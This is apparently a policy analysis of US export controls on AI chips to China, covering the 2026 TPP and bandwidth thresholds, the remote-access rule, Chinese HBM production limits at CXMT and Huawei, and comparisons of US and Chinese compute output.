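The H200 is about 25% below the TPP limit and 26% below the bandwidth limit. The rule's other example, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above that chip's TPP. The B300 exceeds both limits.

"Total DRAM bandwidth" covers HBM in the chip's package as well as GDDR and other memory outside it. It excludes DRAM that the chip reaches over its links to other chips, provided the exporter counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth. Exporters must also report interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, but the rule does not limit them. The H200's 900 GB/s links, which would have failed the 2022 test, now only have to be reported.

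The rule also attaches conditions to each sale:

- **Availability:** the chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- **Volume:** the total TPP exported to China and Macau can't exceed half of the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from the product's launch.
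- **Testing:** an independent laboratory in the United States must check a sample of every shipment for TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity.
- **Use:** military buyers are excluded, and the exporter must name remote users of the chips in China and seven other jurisdictions.

The availability and volume conditions rule out the approach Nvidia took with the A800, H800 and H20. A new chip made only for China would not have been on sale in the United States, and its volume limit, half of American shipments, would be zero. BIS could still license such a chip, but not under the more lenient policy.

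Only exports from the United States qualify, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government simultaneously raised tariffs on semiconductors defined by the same performance thresholds, which gives it a way to collect its share.

### How far the H200 narrows the gap

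Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the highest TPP available in the United States with the highest that Nvidia could export to China. The B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, the fastest chip Nvidia could export under the 2025 rules, but only 3.54 times that of the H200. The ratio under the October 2022 rule was also 3.54, because the H800, which that rule allowed, has the same arithmetic performance as the H200. By this measure, approving the H200 undid the whole effect of the 2023 rule.

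But the two figures depend on using TPP. They imply a TPP of about 56,000 for the B300, which comes from FP4, a format that neither Hopper chip supports. The gap looks different on other measures:

| Measure | B300 compared with H20 | B300 compared with H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 23.6 | 3.54 |
| Peak performance in FP16 or FP8 | 15.2 | 2.3 |
| Memory capacity | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 | 1.7 |
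| TPP per dollar | 5.16 | 2.57 |

Access to the H200 narrows the gap from a factor of 15.2 to 2.3 for training in 16-bit formats, but only from 2.0 to 1.7 for memory-bound programs, where the H20 was already much closer. The policy change therefore matters much more for training and prefill than for decode.

These ratios compare single chips, and they apply only if the controls work and no other supplier offers a comparable chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such a gap can last, and point to Britain's failure to keep its textile machinery from spreading during the first industrial revolution. But in the short run the gap can widen again, because the January 2026 limits are fixed numbers and Nvidia's chips keep getting faster.

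### November 2026: computing power rented abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it. BIS concluded in 2009 that renting out computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore offer a Chinese customer the use of B300s that no one was allowed to ship to China.

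The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, ends much of this freedom. Anyone who supplies restricted chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

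"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dividing by each chip's TPP gives about 758 H200s or 222 B300s. The 758 H200s have 1.5 times the peak FP16 performance of the 222 B300s and twice their memory bandwidth. A customer that can't use FP4 would get more from the H200s, because the B300's FP4 performance counts towards the threshold even if it goes unused.

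A cluster under the threshold can still complete substantial training runs. At an MFU of 40%, 758 H200s perform about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day. They could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's in five and a half months, and one the size of V4-Pro's in just over a year.

The threshold also applies to "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work as a single system, so operators can't avoid it by splitting one cluster among several buildings. But inference doesn't need that kind of link, so separate sites with 700 chips each could all serve the same model, and each might stay under the limit. The rule seems likely to constrain training more than inference, unless BIS interprets "linked" broadly.

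Other parts of the rule deal with chips that might reach China through third countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the exporter meets reporting requirements. Chip factories also have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a designer in a restricted country is not an advanced AI chip. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

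BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and ordered its release. CNN's sources in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) said the Commerce Department had resisted it for some time. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it the first good-faith attempt in a year and a half to close loopholes in the controls. The rule's effect depends on enforcement, which remains with the Commerce Department. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

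### How well TPP predicts performance

The November rule measures only arithmetic performance, although the January rule had just added memory bandwidth. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Princeton computer architects Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) examined how much such choices matter. They identified TPP, link bandwidth and performance density as the chip features the rules limited. They then searched through chip designs that met those limits and simulated how fast each would run a large language model.

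The best compliant designs were 4% faster in prefill and 27% faster in decode than a baseline chip whose export the rules restricted. The gain in prefill is small because the rules cap arithmetic. They did not cap memory bandwidth, so a designer can speed up decode by putting more of the chip's area and budget into memory.

Two other simulations also find that a chip with less arithmetic throughput can decode almost as fast. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) compares the GA100, the A100's die, with a design that has much less arithmetic throughput. The smaller design takes 3.25 times as long for prefill but is only 0.1% slower at decode, and it needs 57.8% of the area. If prefill speed is proportional to arithmetic throughput, its TPP would be about 1,500, below every threshold in the 2023 rule. In *SPAD* (2025), a proposed chip for decode keeps 97%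 of a simulated H100's decode performance with 36% less die area and 28% less power. It falls behind with batches of 256 users or more, where arithmetic throughput matters more.

Ning and Wentzlaff also tested how well different measures predict the speed of a workload. Designs with the same theoretical performance can run a model at widely different speeds, so a regulator can't tell how useful a chip will be from that number alone. Adding limits on architectural features to the performance limit made the range of speeds 42.4 times narrower in the best case.

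Huawei's chips show the same problem on a smaller scale. The 950PR and the Atlas 950 version of the 950DT each have a TPP of about 7,800, so a limit on TPP alone would treat them the same, although the 950DT can decode up to 2.5 times as fast.

The 2023 rule is stricter for chips designed or marketed for data centres than for others, so a chip's treatment depends partly on how its vendor markets it. Ning and Wentzlaff argue that rules should instead distinguish the two groups by measurable features of the chip's architecture. Regulators could then allow gaming chips whose design limits how well they run AI models, and spare a large market that the controls aren't meant to affect.

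### Arguments for and against a bandwidth threshold

If the aim is to limit inference, the evidence for restricting memory bandwidth is strong. The simulated designs lose little decode speed when their arithmetic throughput is cut, and the H20 shows the same in real hardware. A rule that limits only TPP therefore barely restricts decode, which takes a larger share of the computing developers need because reasoning models and coding agents generate far more tokens than earlier chatbots did.

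A bandwidth limit can't replace the limit on arithmetic, because it would do little to slow training. Changes in model design have weakened it even for decode: the H100 has less bandwidth than the H20 but runs latent attention faster. The January 2026 rule uses both measures, which is the sounder approach, but its thresholds are high enough to admit the H200.

Gaming chips make any threshold harder to set. In *America's Commercial Sanctions on China Could Get Much Worse*, written before the link limit was removed, Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security warned that limiting computing power alone would be simpler but could catch the graphics chips in gaming PCs. In 2023 the controls caught Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia replaced it in China with a version about a tenth slower.

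A limit on memory bandwidth would also cover gaming cards. Nvidia's best, the RTX 5090, has 1,792 GB/s, more than Huawei's 950PR. The version for China originally had the same memory, but in August 2025 Nvidia replaced it with one that has 24 GB and 1,344 GB/s, presumably to stay under the limit of 1,400 GB/s. Regulators could partly avoid this problem by combining the bandwidth limit with one on memory capacity or link bandwidth. Gaming cards have 32 GB or less and no fast links to one another, while an H20 has three times that much memory and 900 GB/s of link bandwidth.

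The definition of memory bandwidth counts only DRAM, which leaves a gap for chips that rely on SRAM. NVIDIA now sells an inference chip, the LPU, with 150 TB/s of on-chip SRAM bandwidth. This is 23 times the January limit, but none of it counts. The gap is narrower than that figure suggests, because the LPU's TPP would still count and a large model needs hundreds of such chips. To close the gap, regulators would have to count SRAM capacity as well as bandwidth. The shared memory in an ordinary H100 already delivers about 31 TB/s, so a bandwidth limit low enough to catch the LPU might also catch chips that keep only small amounts of data in SRAM.

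Vendors redesign their chips to fit any published limit. Nvidia came within 1.3% of the TPP limit with the H20 and within 0.2% of the bandwidth limit with the RTX Pro 6000D. The second redesign was worse for the buyer, because the chip lost most of its advantage in decode. But buyers can combine chips to get more bandwidth. Three RTX Pro 6000Ds have 4.2 TB/s between them, slightly more than one H20, though they lack its fast links, so a model divided among them would lose time to communication. A limit on the bandwidth of a single chip therefore works better when the rules also restrict links. The April 2025 letter restricted them, but the January 2026 rule does not.

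### China's limits on imports

Chinese regulators began to discourage purchases of the H20 within weeks of the US decision to allow them again. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The agency referred to calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contain any means of remote access or control.

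In August Bloomberg reported that the authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. The Financial Times traced part of the reaction to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remark that the United States wanted to sell China enough to make its developers dependent on American technology, but not the best US chips. In September the newspaper reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D.

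The Chinese government also had an industrial motive. Every order for an H20 was one that Huawei or another domestic chipmaker didn't get, and Chinese software improves faster when more developers have to use it. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the authorities had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed.

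Few H20s seem to have arrived after the American reversal. Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October 2025 and said that large orders never came. At the price of $12,000 to $15,000 each that Reuters had reported earlier, those sales amount to 3,300 to 4,200 chips.

The Chinese government faced a harder choice over the H200, which has 1.8 times the FP16 peak of Huawei's fastest 950DT and 20% more memory bandwidth, because Chinese developers were short of chips for training. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officers had been told not to let H200s in. Later that month it reported that the government had approved purchases of more than 400,000 by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Approving only some purchases lets the government relieve the most urgent shortages and still direct other buyers to domestic chips.

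Chips approved for export may not be delivered. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers, but that the company had earned no revenue from them and didn't know whether China would allow them in. Neither government publishes deliveries by chip model, and US law keeps the details of export licences confidential. Estimates of how many licensed H200s have arrived since then therefore depend on disclosures by Nvidia and its customers.

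## How the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits Chinese chip output

If few H200s reach China, its developers depend on Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, which need both logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Logic dies, which factories make on silicon discs called wafers, are easier to get. SemiAnalysis estimates that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Huawei's Ascend dies, and that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. HBM is scarcer because the United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024, and China's largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), is only starting to produce it.

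### How manufacturers make HBM

An HBM stack goes through four main stages:

1. **DRAM wafers.** A factory makes several hundred memory dies on each wafer. It also etches thousands of narrow holes through each die and fills them with copper, so that signals can pass from one layer to the next. Engineers call these through-silicon vias.
2. **Thinning and cutting.** Machines grind the wafer down to about 50 micrometres, thinner than a sheet of paper, and cut it into dies.
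3. **Stacking.** The manufacturer places 8 or 12 dies on a base die, which exchanges data with the processor, and bonds each layer to the one below through tiny metal contacts.
4. **Packaging.** The chipmaker's contractor mounts the finished stacks beside the logic die on an interposer.

Manufacturers test dies before stacking them, but thinning and bonding can still crack a die or leave a contact open. One bad layer usually ruins the whole stack, including the good dies in it. If every layer has the same chance of surviving, the stack's yield is that chance raised to the power of the number of layers:

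| Success rate per layer | Yield with 8 layers | Yield with 12 layers | Yield with 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 96% | 72% | 61% | 52% |
| 84% | 25% | 12% | 6% |

CXMT's yield on HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200 and B300, is 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at the South Korean market leader SK Hynix, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). For a stack of eight layers, success rates of 84% and 96% per layer would produce roughly those yields. CXMT's actual rate per layer may be higher than 84%, since the reported yield may also count dies that were defective before stacking.

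Packaging causes further losses, and a failed package can waste the logic dies and all the stacks in it. According to Tom's Hardware, assembly could limit Chinese HBM supply even if CXMT makes enough good DRAM dies.

### Why three companies dominate supply

SK Hynix earned 50% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by Reuters. CXMT was the fourth-largest DRAM supplier, with 10% of DRAM revenue, but an HBM manufacturer also has to learn to stack DRAM at high yield, which the three leaders have practised over several generations of HBM. Samsung was selling HBM4 in July 2026, when CXMT was still preparing to produce HBM3E.

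Export controls make it harder for CXMT to catch up. Epoch AI lists the tools for stacking dies and finds that US controls cover the equipment for filling vias with metal and some of the equipment for etching them. Most of the tools for cutting, aligning and bonding are uncontrolled. China also has experienced packaging companies, so its disadvantage is probably greatest in the earlier stages.

The leading manufacturers can't quickly expand supply either. In June 2026 Micron's chief executive said that new supply depends on factories that take a long time to build, and the company expected shortages to last beyond 2027, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia alone uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026.

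### From wafers to finished chips

When memory is the scarcest part, it sets the number of chips:

**chips = wafers × stacks per wafer × yield ÷ stacks per chip**

Here yield is the share of possible stacks that end up in working chips, so it includes packaging losses.

Epoch AI's inputs allow an estimate for Huawei's Ascend 950DT in 2026. They start with a SemiAnalysis forecast of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM each month by year-end: 5,000 in 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

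- **Wafers.** At 30,000 a month, CXMT would process 360,000 wafers in a year. But it reaches that rate only in December, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Epoch AI says these two adjustments cut its estimate of output fourfold, which leaves about 90,000 wafers.
- **Huawei's share.** Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output, or 67,500 wafers. It also gets everything from XMC, a smaller manufacturer in Wuhan that produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. That brings the total to 76,500.
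- **Stacks per wafer.** A wafer has room for about 560 dies of 110 mm², the approximate size of those in the H100's memory. That is enough for 70 stacks of eight.
- **Stacks per chip.** Each 950DT needs four.

If every stack worked, these wafers would supply 1.34 million chips. Epoch AI estimates 240,000, which implies an overall yield of about 18%. Epoch AI assumes elsewhere that 80% of Ascend packages work, which would put the yield of the stacks themselves at 22.5%. The estimate is plausible because this stack yield is within the range that Reuters reported for HBM3E a month later.

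If CXMT matched SK Hynix's 70% yield, the same wafers would supply enough memory for about 750,000 chips. Better yields could therefore triple Huawei's output of 950DTs without any new factories.

### Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Most of them use either foreign HBM or none at all:

| Chip | Units | Memory | Share of units | Share of total memory bandwidth |
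|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | probably LPDDR from CXMT | 50% | 31% |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM, mainly from the foreign stockpile | 29% | 36% |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | HBM, mainly from CXMT and XMC | 21% | 33% |

Epoch AI attributes 80,000 of the 950DTs and, indirectly, 150,000 of the 910Cs to smuggled memory, though it calls the amount smuggled highly speculative. Only 240,000 chips, 16% of the total, use Chinese HBM.

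The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units. But this match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 950PR figure, which makes up half of the total, also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

### The stockpile

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 rule took effect. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and its start, according to The Decoder. Most of the Samsung memory was HBM2E in 16 GB stacks. A 910C needs eight such stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

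Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had 2.8 million stacks of stockpiled high-bandwidth memory left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks. By then Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. At a packaging yield of 80%, those chips used up 7.6 million stacks. At the same yield, the remaining stacks would supply 280,000 more 910Cs.

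This number depends heavily on Huawei's assumed share. At 70% it would fall to about 150,000 chips, and at 90% it would rise to about 410,000. SemiAnalysis had expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI expects this to happen in 2026.

Huawei can't use its old HBM2E memory to make more 950DTs. Each of the chip's four memory positions needs a stack of at least 24 GB, and HBM2E is too slow to reach 4 TB/s with four stacks. Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei loses most of its memory supply for the 910C, which accounts for more than a third of the memory bandwidth in Huawei's 2026 output.

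### Why the Ascend 950 comes in two versions

Huawei's production schedule for the 950 series follows the supply of memory. The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR. Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter, by which time CXMT was supposed to have expanded its HBM lines.

Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT's memory HiZQ 2.0, but hasn't explained where or how they are made, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory could also be a custom design from CXMT rather than standard LPDDR.

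If the 750,000 950PRs had four HBM stacks each, Huawei would have needed another 3 million working stacks, about three times what Epoch AI estimates CXMT and XMC can supply it. Huawei could make these chips without HBM, but each has 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth instead of 4 TB/s, which mainly slows decode.

Memory supply probably also explains why Huawei lists the 950DT with either 144 GB or 96 GB, both at 4 TB/s. If the smaller version were a 144 GB chip with one faulty stack, it would have 108 GB and 3 TB/s. Epoch AI therefore concludes that the 96 GB version has four shorter stacks, with eight layers instead of twelve. Shorter stacks use fewer dies and fail less often, so at a success rate of 84% per layer, a wafer would supply enough memory for three times as many 96 GB chips as 144 GB chips.

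### CXMT's progress in late 2026

Forecasts have repeatedly set too early a date for Chinese HBM production. Mujtaba reported in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT had postponed HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, to the second half of 2026. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributed delays to technical barriers and requirements to use domestic suppliers. It described another Chinese manufacturer, JHICC, as limited to small amounts of the older HBM2E.

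In August The Information reported in *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. In October Reuters' sources said that the company had sent samples to several chip designers and expected to begin limited production by the end of the year. CXMT was going ahead despite low yields because Chinese chipmakers couldn't get enough memory elsewhere. In late November Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume.

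Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory in 2026 looks high, because wafers that CXMT starts in December won't become finished chips until about May 2027. For the estimate to be right, CXMT would need to have supplied Huawei with older HBM for months without either company saying so. This is possible, since Huawei already ships HBM without naming its source.

CXMT's memory may also be too slow. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. A stack of HBM3 delivers 819 GB/s, so four stacks would give the 950DT about 3.3 TB/s, 18% less than advertised.

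Huawei also plans to present an HBM design in February 2027 with data connections twice as dense as those in the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). Denser connections could raise bandwidth per stack, but it is not yet clear how close the design is to production.

### What the shortage does to prices

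Reuters reported in September 2026 that Chinese chipmakers had raised their prices because of the cost of HBM:

| Card | Earlier price (yuan) | September 2026 price (yuan) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | about 170,000–210,000 in July | over 250,000 | 20–50% |
| Ascend 950PR | about 60,000 in January | over 80,000 | about 30% |
| Ascend 910C | about 90,000 in January | over 110,000 | about 20% |

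The 950DT costs about three times as much as the 950PR, although both use the same logic dies. The memory probably accounts for much of the difference, but buyers may also pay more for the 950DT because it is better for training. For about the price of one 950DT, an operator could buy three 950PRs, with 4.8 TB/s of combined bandwidth, but would need more servers and power and would have to split its models across more chips.

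The increase also changes a comparison by Epoch AI, which assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. If the 950DT costs about $37,000, as Reuters reported, the B300 offers nearly twice as much, and its lead in FP4 performance per dollar grows from 3.4 times to more than six. Chinese companies can't legally import the B300, so these ratios show how much more they pay for computing power than buyers of the B300 do.

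*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a press report that Huawei has told some clients to source their own HBM. Other Chinese designers compete for the same memory. 观察者网 cites a securities firm's report that Cambricon's next flagship has 196 GB of HBM3, twice as much as the smaller 950DT. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall to 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028 as such rivals grow.

### The forecast to 2028

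If CXMT's production rises steadily between the forecast year-end rates, the company will start about 726,000 HBM wafers in time for chips finished in 2028, eight times as many as for 2026. Huawei's share, including XMC's output, would be about 544,000 wafers, seven times as many as for 2026.

The number of finished chips would grow only about fourfold, because newer chips need more memory. The Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, has 288 GB of memory at 9.6 TB/s, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Its capacity is three times that of the smaller 950DT. Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's total memory bandwidth in 2028 implies about a million of these chips. To supply enough memory for them, CXMT and XMC would have to get about 1.7 times as much usable memory from each wafer as in 2026.

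Epoch AI divides Nvidia's lead over Huawei into the amount of memory each company gets and what its chips do with each gigabyte. The Huawei side counts only chips with Chinese HBM:

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
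| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The gap in memory shrinks to less than a sixth of its original size, but the gap in compute only halves. Huawei is giving its next chip twice the arithmetic performance and three times the memory of the smaller 950DT, so compute per gigabyte falls by a third. Nvidia may instead increase compute per gigabyte. According to early reports, its Rubin Ultra chip would have 1 TB of memory, but Nvidia is now considering versions with as little as 192 GB because memory is scarce and expensive.

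Epoch AI assumes that Rubin Ultra has 256 GB of memory, and the forecast is sensitive to this choice. If the chip had 1 TB and the same speed, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many from the same memory supply. Its lead in compute per gigabyte would be a little over twofold, and its lead in total compute would be about 25-fold instead of 100-fold.

Huawei could also put less memory in each chip. The memory for a million 960DTs would be enough for about 2.9 million 950DTs with 96 GB each. Together, these would have 40% to 50% more arithmetic performance and about 25% more bandwidth than the million 960DTs. But Huawei would need more logic dies and three times as many packages, so SMIC's output or packaging capacity could then limit production.

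### More optimistic plans and the outlook for 2030

Other reports suggest much faster growth. Digital Today reports that CXMT plans to switch 60,000 wafers a month, 20% of its capacity, to HBM, twice the rate in Epoch AI's model for the end of 2026. At a yield of 18%, a year's output at that rate would be enough for 2.3 million 950DTs if all the memory went into them. CXMT has already raised its DRAM capacity from 100,000 wafers a month at the start of 2024 to 290,000 at the end of 2025, according to CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working*. Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output* reports that CXMT also plans dedicated HBM3 lines in Shanghai and that the flash-memory maker YMTC is moving into HBM assembly.

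These plans show how much silicon China could devote to HBM, but not how much of the resulting memory will work. If CXMT processed 60,000 wafers a month at an 18% yield, it would get the same amount of usable memory as from 30,000 wafers at a 36% yield. Expanding faster could also mean lower yields at first, because engineers need time to find and fix defects on new production lines.

By 2030 the number of wafers may matter less. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by then and to devote more than 30% of it to HBM, compared with about 9% in 2026. That would give it about ten times the HBM capacity it has at the end of 2026. Epoch AI also considers a more optimistic case in which China as a whole processes 600,000 HBM wafers a month, an 18-fold increase. Even then, Huawei's annual computing output would be 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. This estimate is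 rough because it assumes an Ascend 980 with 384 GB of memory and eight times the 950's FP4 performance, and Huawei hasn't published specifications for that chip.

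## Comparing the effective compute of the United States and China

A limited supply of memory keeps Huawei's chip output small, and each of its chips also does less work than one of Nvidia's. An Nvidia chip fetches data from memory about twice as fast as a Huawei chip and does up to ten times as much work when training a large model.

### Four Huawei chips for one of Nvidia's

In July 2026 a transcript of a private meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and potential investors spread online. In it, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series (Blackwell) chips. In the newsletter Tech Buzz China, Cunningham compared this four-to-one ratio with datasheets and with a model of how fast the chips run large language models, and found it reasonable for inference but far too favourable to Huawei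 for training.

The table compares the GB300, which is the B300 as sold in 72-chip racks, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT.

| Measure | 950DTs needed to match one GB300 | What produces the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 | 288 GB against 144 GB, and 8 TB/s against 4 |
| Peak performance in the same format | about 5 | 2,500 TFLOP/s against 547 in FP16 |
| Inference | 2.9–3.3 | some steps wait for memory, others for arithmetic |
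| Training a frontier model | 8–10 | the gap in peak performance, plus lower utilisation and more lost time |

In 16-bit arithmetic, one Blackwell chip equals about three of Huawei's older 910Cs, or 4.5 to 5.1 of its newer 950-series chips, because Huawei gave the 950 series less 16-bit computing power than the 910C. Liang's figure falls between these two ratios.

The inference ratio lies between those for memory and arithmetic because serving a model uses both. A GB300 is twice as fast as a 950DT on steps limited by memory and nearly five times as fast on steps limited by arithmetic. If it spent 60% of its time on memory-limited steps and 40% on arithmetic-limited ones, it would be about 3.1 times as fast overall, which is the middle of Cunningham's range. The ratio would be closer to two for a service with long conversations and few users per chip, and closer to five for one that mostly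 processes new prompts.

These ratios are modelled and can be checked only roughly against the available tests. In SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark, a rack of 72 GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends running DeepSeek-V4-Pro could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion a day, or 190 to 300 million per chip. On these figures, the GB300 is 3.7 to 5.7 times as fast, but the benchmark used shorter prompts and software tuned for Nvidia's chips. MiniMax's claim to match GB300 speeds on the 950DT partly reflects the design of its M4 model, which moves part of its KV cache to solid-state drives to save HBM, as Downing reports.

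Even at four to one, 16,000 Ascends can do a lot of work, and they are only about 1% of the number Huawei is likely to make in 2026. Cunningham estimates that they could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran the smaller V4-Flash. DeepSeek's paying customers use roughly 3 to 10 trillion a day, so the fleet could probably serve all of them and still have capacity for much of the company's post-training.

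### Why the training ratio is so much larger

Cunningham's estimates for a training run the size of Kimi K3's show where the factor of eight to ten comes from. Moonshot hasn't said how much text it used, so Cunningham assumes the same 35 trillion tokens as for LongCat-2.0 and gets about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 50,000 950DTs would need about 49 days for the run, and a cluster of 50,000 GB300s would need about five.

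- **950DT:** 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations ÷ 50,000 chips ÷ 49 days ≈ 113 TFLOP/s per chip, or 21% of its FP16 peak
- **GB300:** 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations ÷ 50,000 chips ÷ 5 days ≈ 1,110 TFLOP/s per chip, or 44% of its FP16 peak

The GB300's higher peak accounts for a factor of 4.6, and its cluster's higher utilisation accounts for another 2.1, for a combined factor of 9.8.

The second factor is less certain. A figure of 44% after all interruptions would be better than most published runs on Nvidia chips. At 40% MFU and 90% productive time, a GB300 would average 900 TFLOP/s, and the ratio would fall to just under eight. Huawei's side is also uncertain, since Cunningham's estimate for the 950DT cluster ranges from 33 to 146 days, depending on utilisation and failures. Feng (2026) described the same split in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reporting in June 2026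 that Chinese chips were succeeding in inference but struggling with training.

### Energy per token

Cunningham estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300, while a 910C uses roughly three times as much.

The 910C's figure is consistent with the systems' power ratings. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses 1.46 kW per chip and Nvidia's GB200 rack uses 2.01 kW. A 910C therefore draws about 72% as much power as a Blackwell chip, counting its share of the switches and optics. If it produces a quarter as many tokens, it uses 2.9 times as much energy per token.

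The 950DT's figure is more surprising. If the chip does a third of a GB300's work at the same energy per token, its system can draw only about 650 W per chip, less than half of what the CloudMatrix draws. Halving a whole system's power in one generation is a lot to expect, even though the 950DT has smaller dies than the 910C, half as many memory stacks, and support for FP8 and FP4, so this estimate needs measurements to back it up. If it is right, electricity will hardly limit Chinese inference.

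### How much each company produces

Epoch AI puts Huawei's output in 2026 at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million. Both figures use peak FP8 performance, or FP16 for the 910C:

- 1.07 million chips of the 950 series × 0.51 ≈ 0.55 million H100-equivalents
- 430,000 910Cs × 0.76 ≈ 0.33 million
- 5.9 million Nvidia chips × 3.9 ≈ 23 million

Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip has 6.6 times the peak performance, so it produces 26 times as much computing power. Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty range. The estimate uses the 950's announced peak of 1 PFLOP/s. With the 919 TFLOP/s of the versions in Huawei's cabinets, Huawei's total would be about 820,000.

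Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published an earlier forecast, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, in December 2025. Its middle case is based on the highest public estimates of Huawei's production, and its high case assumes twice as many chips.

| Input for 2026 | Epoch AI | McGuire, middle case | McGuire, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips | 1.5 million | 1 million | 2 million |
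| Types | half 950PR, the rest 910C and 950DT | half 910C, half 950 series | half 910C, half 950 series |
| Nvidia chips | 5.9 million | 6.75 million | 6.75 million |
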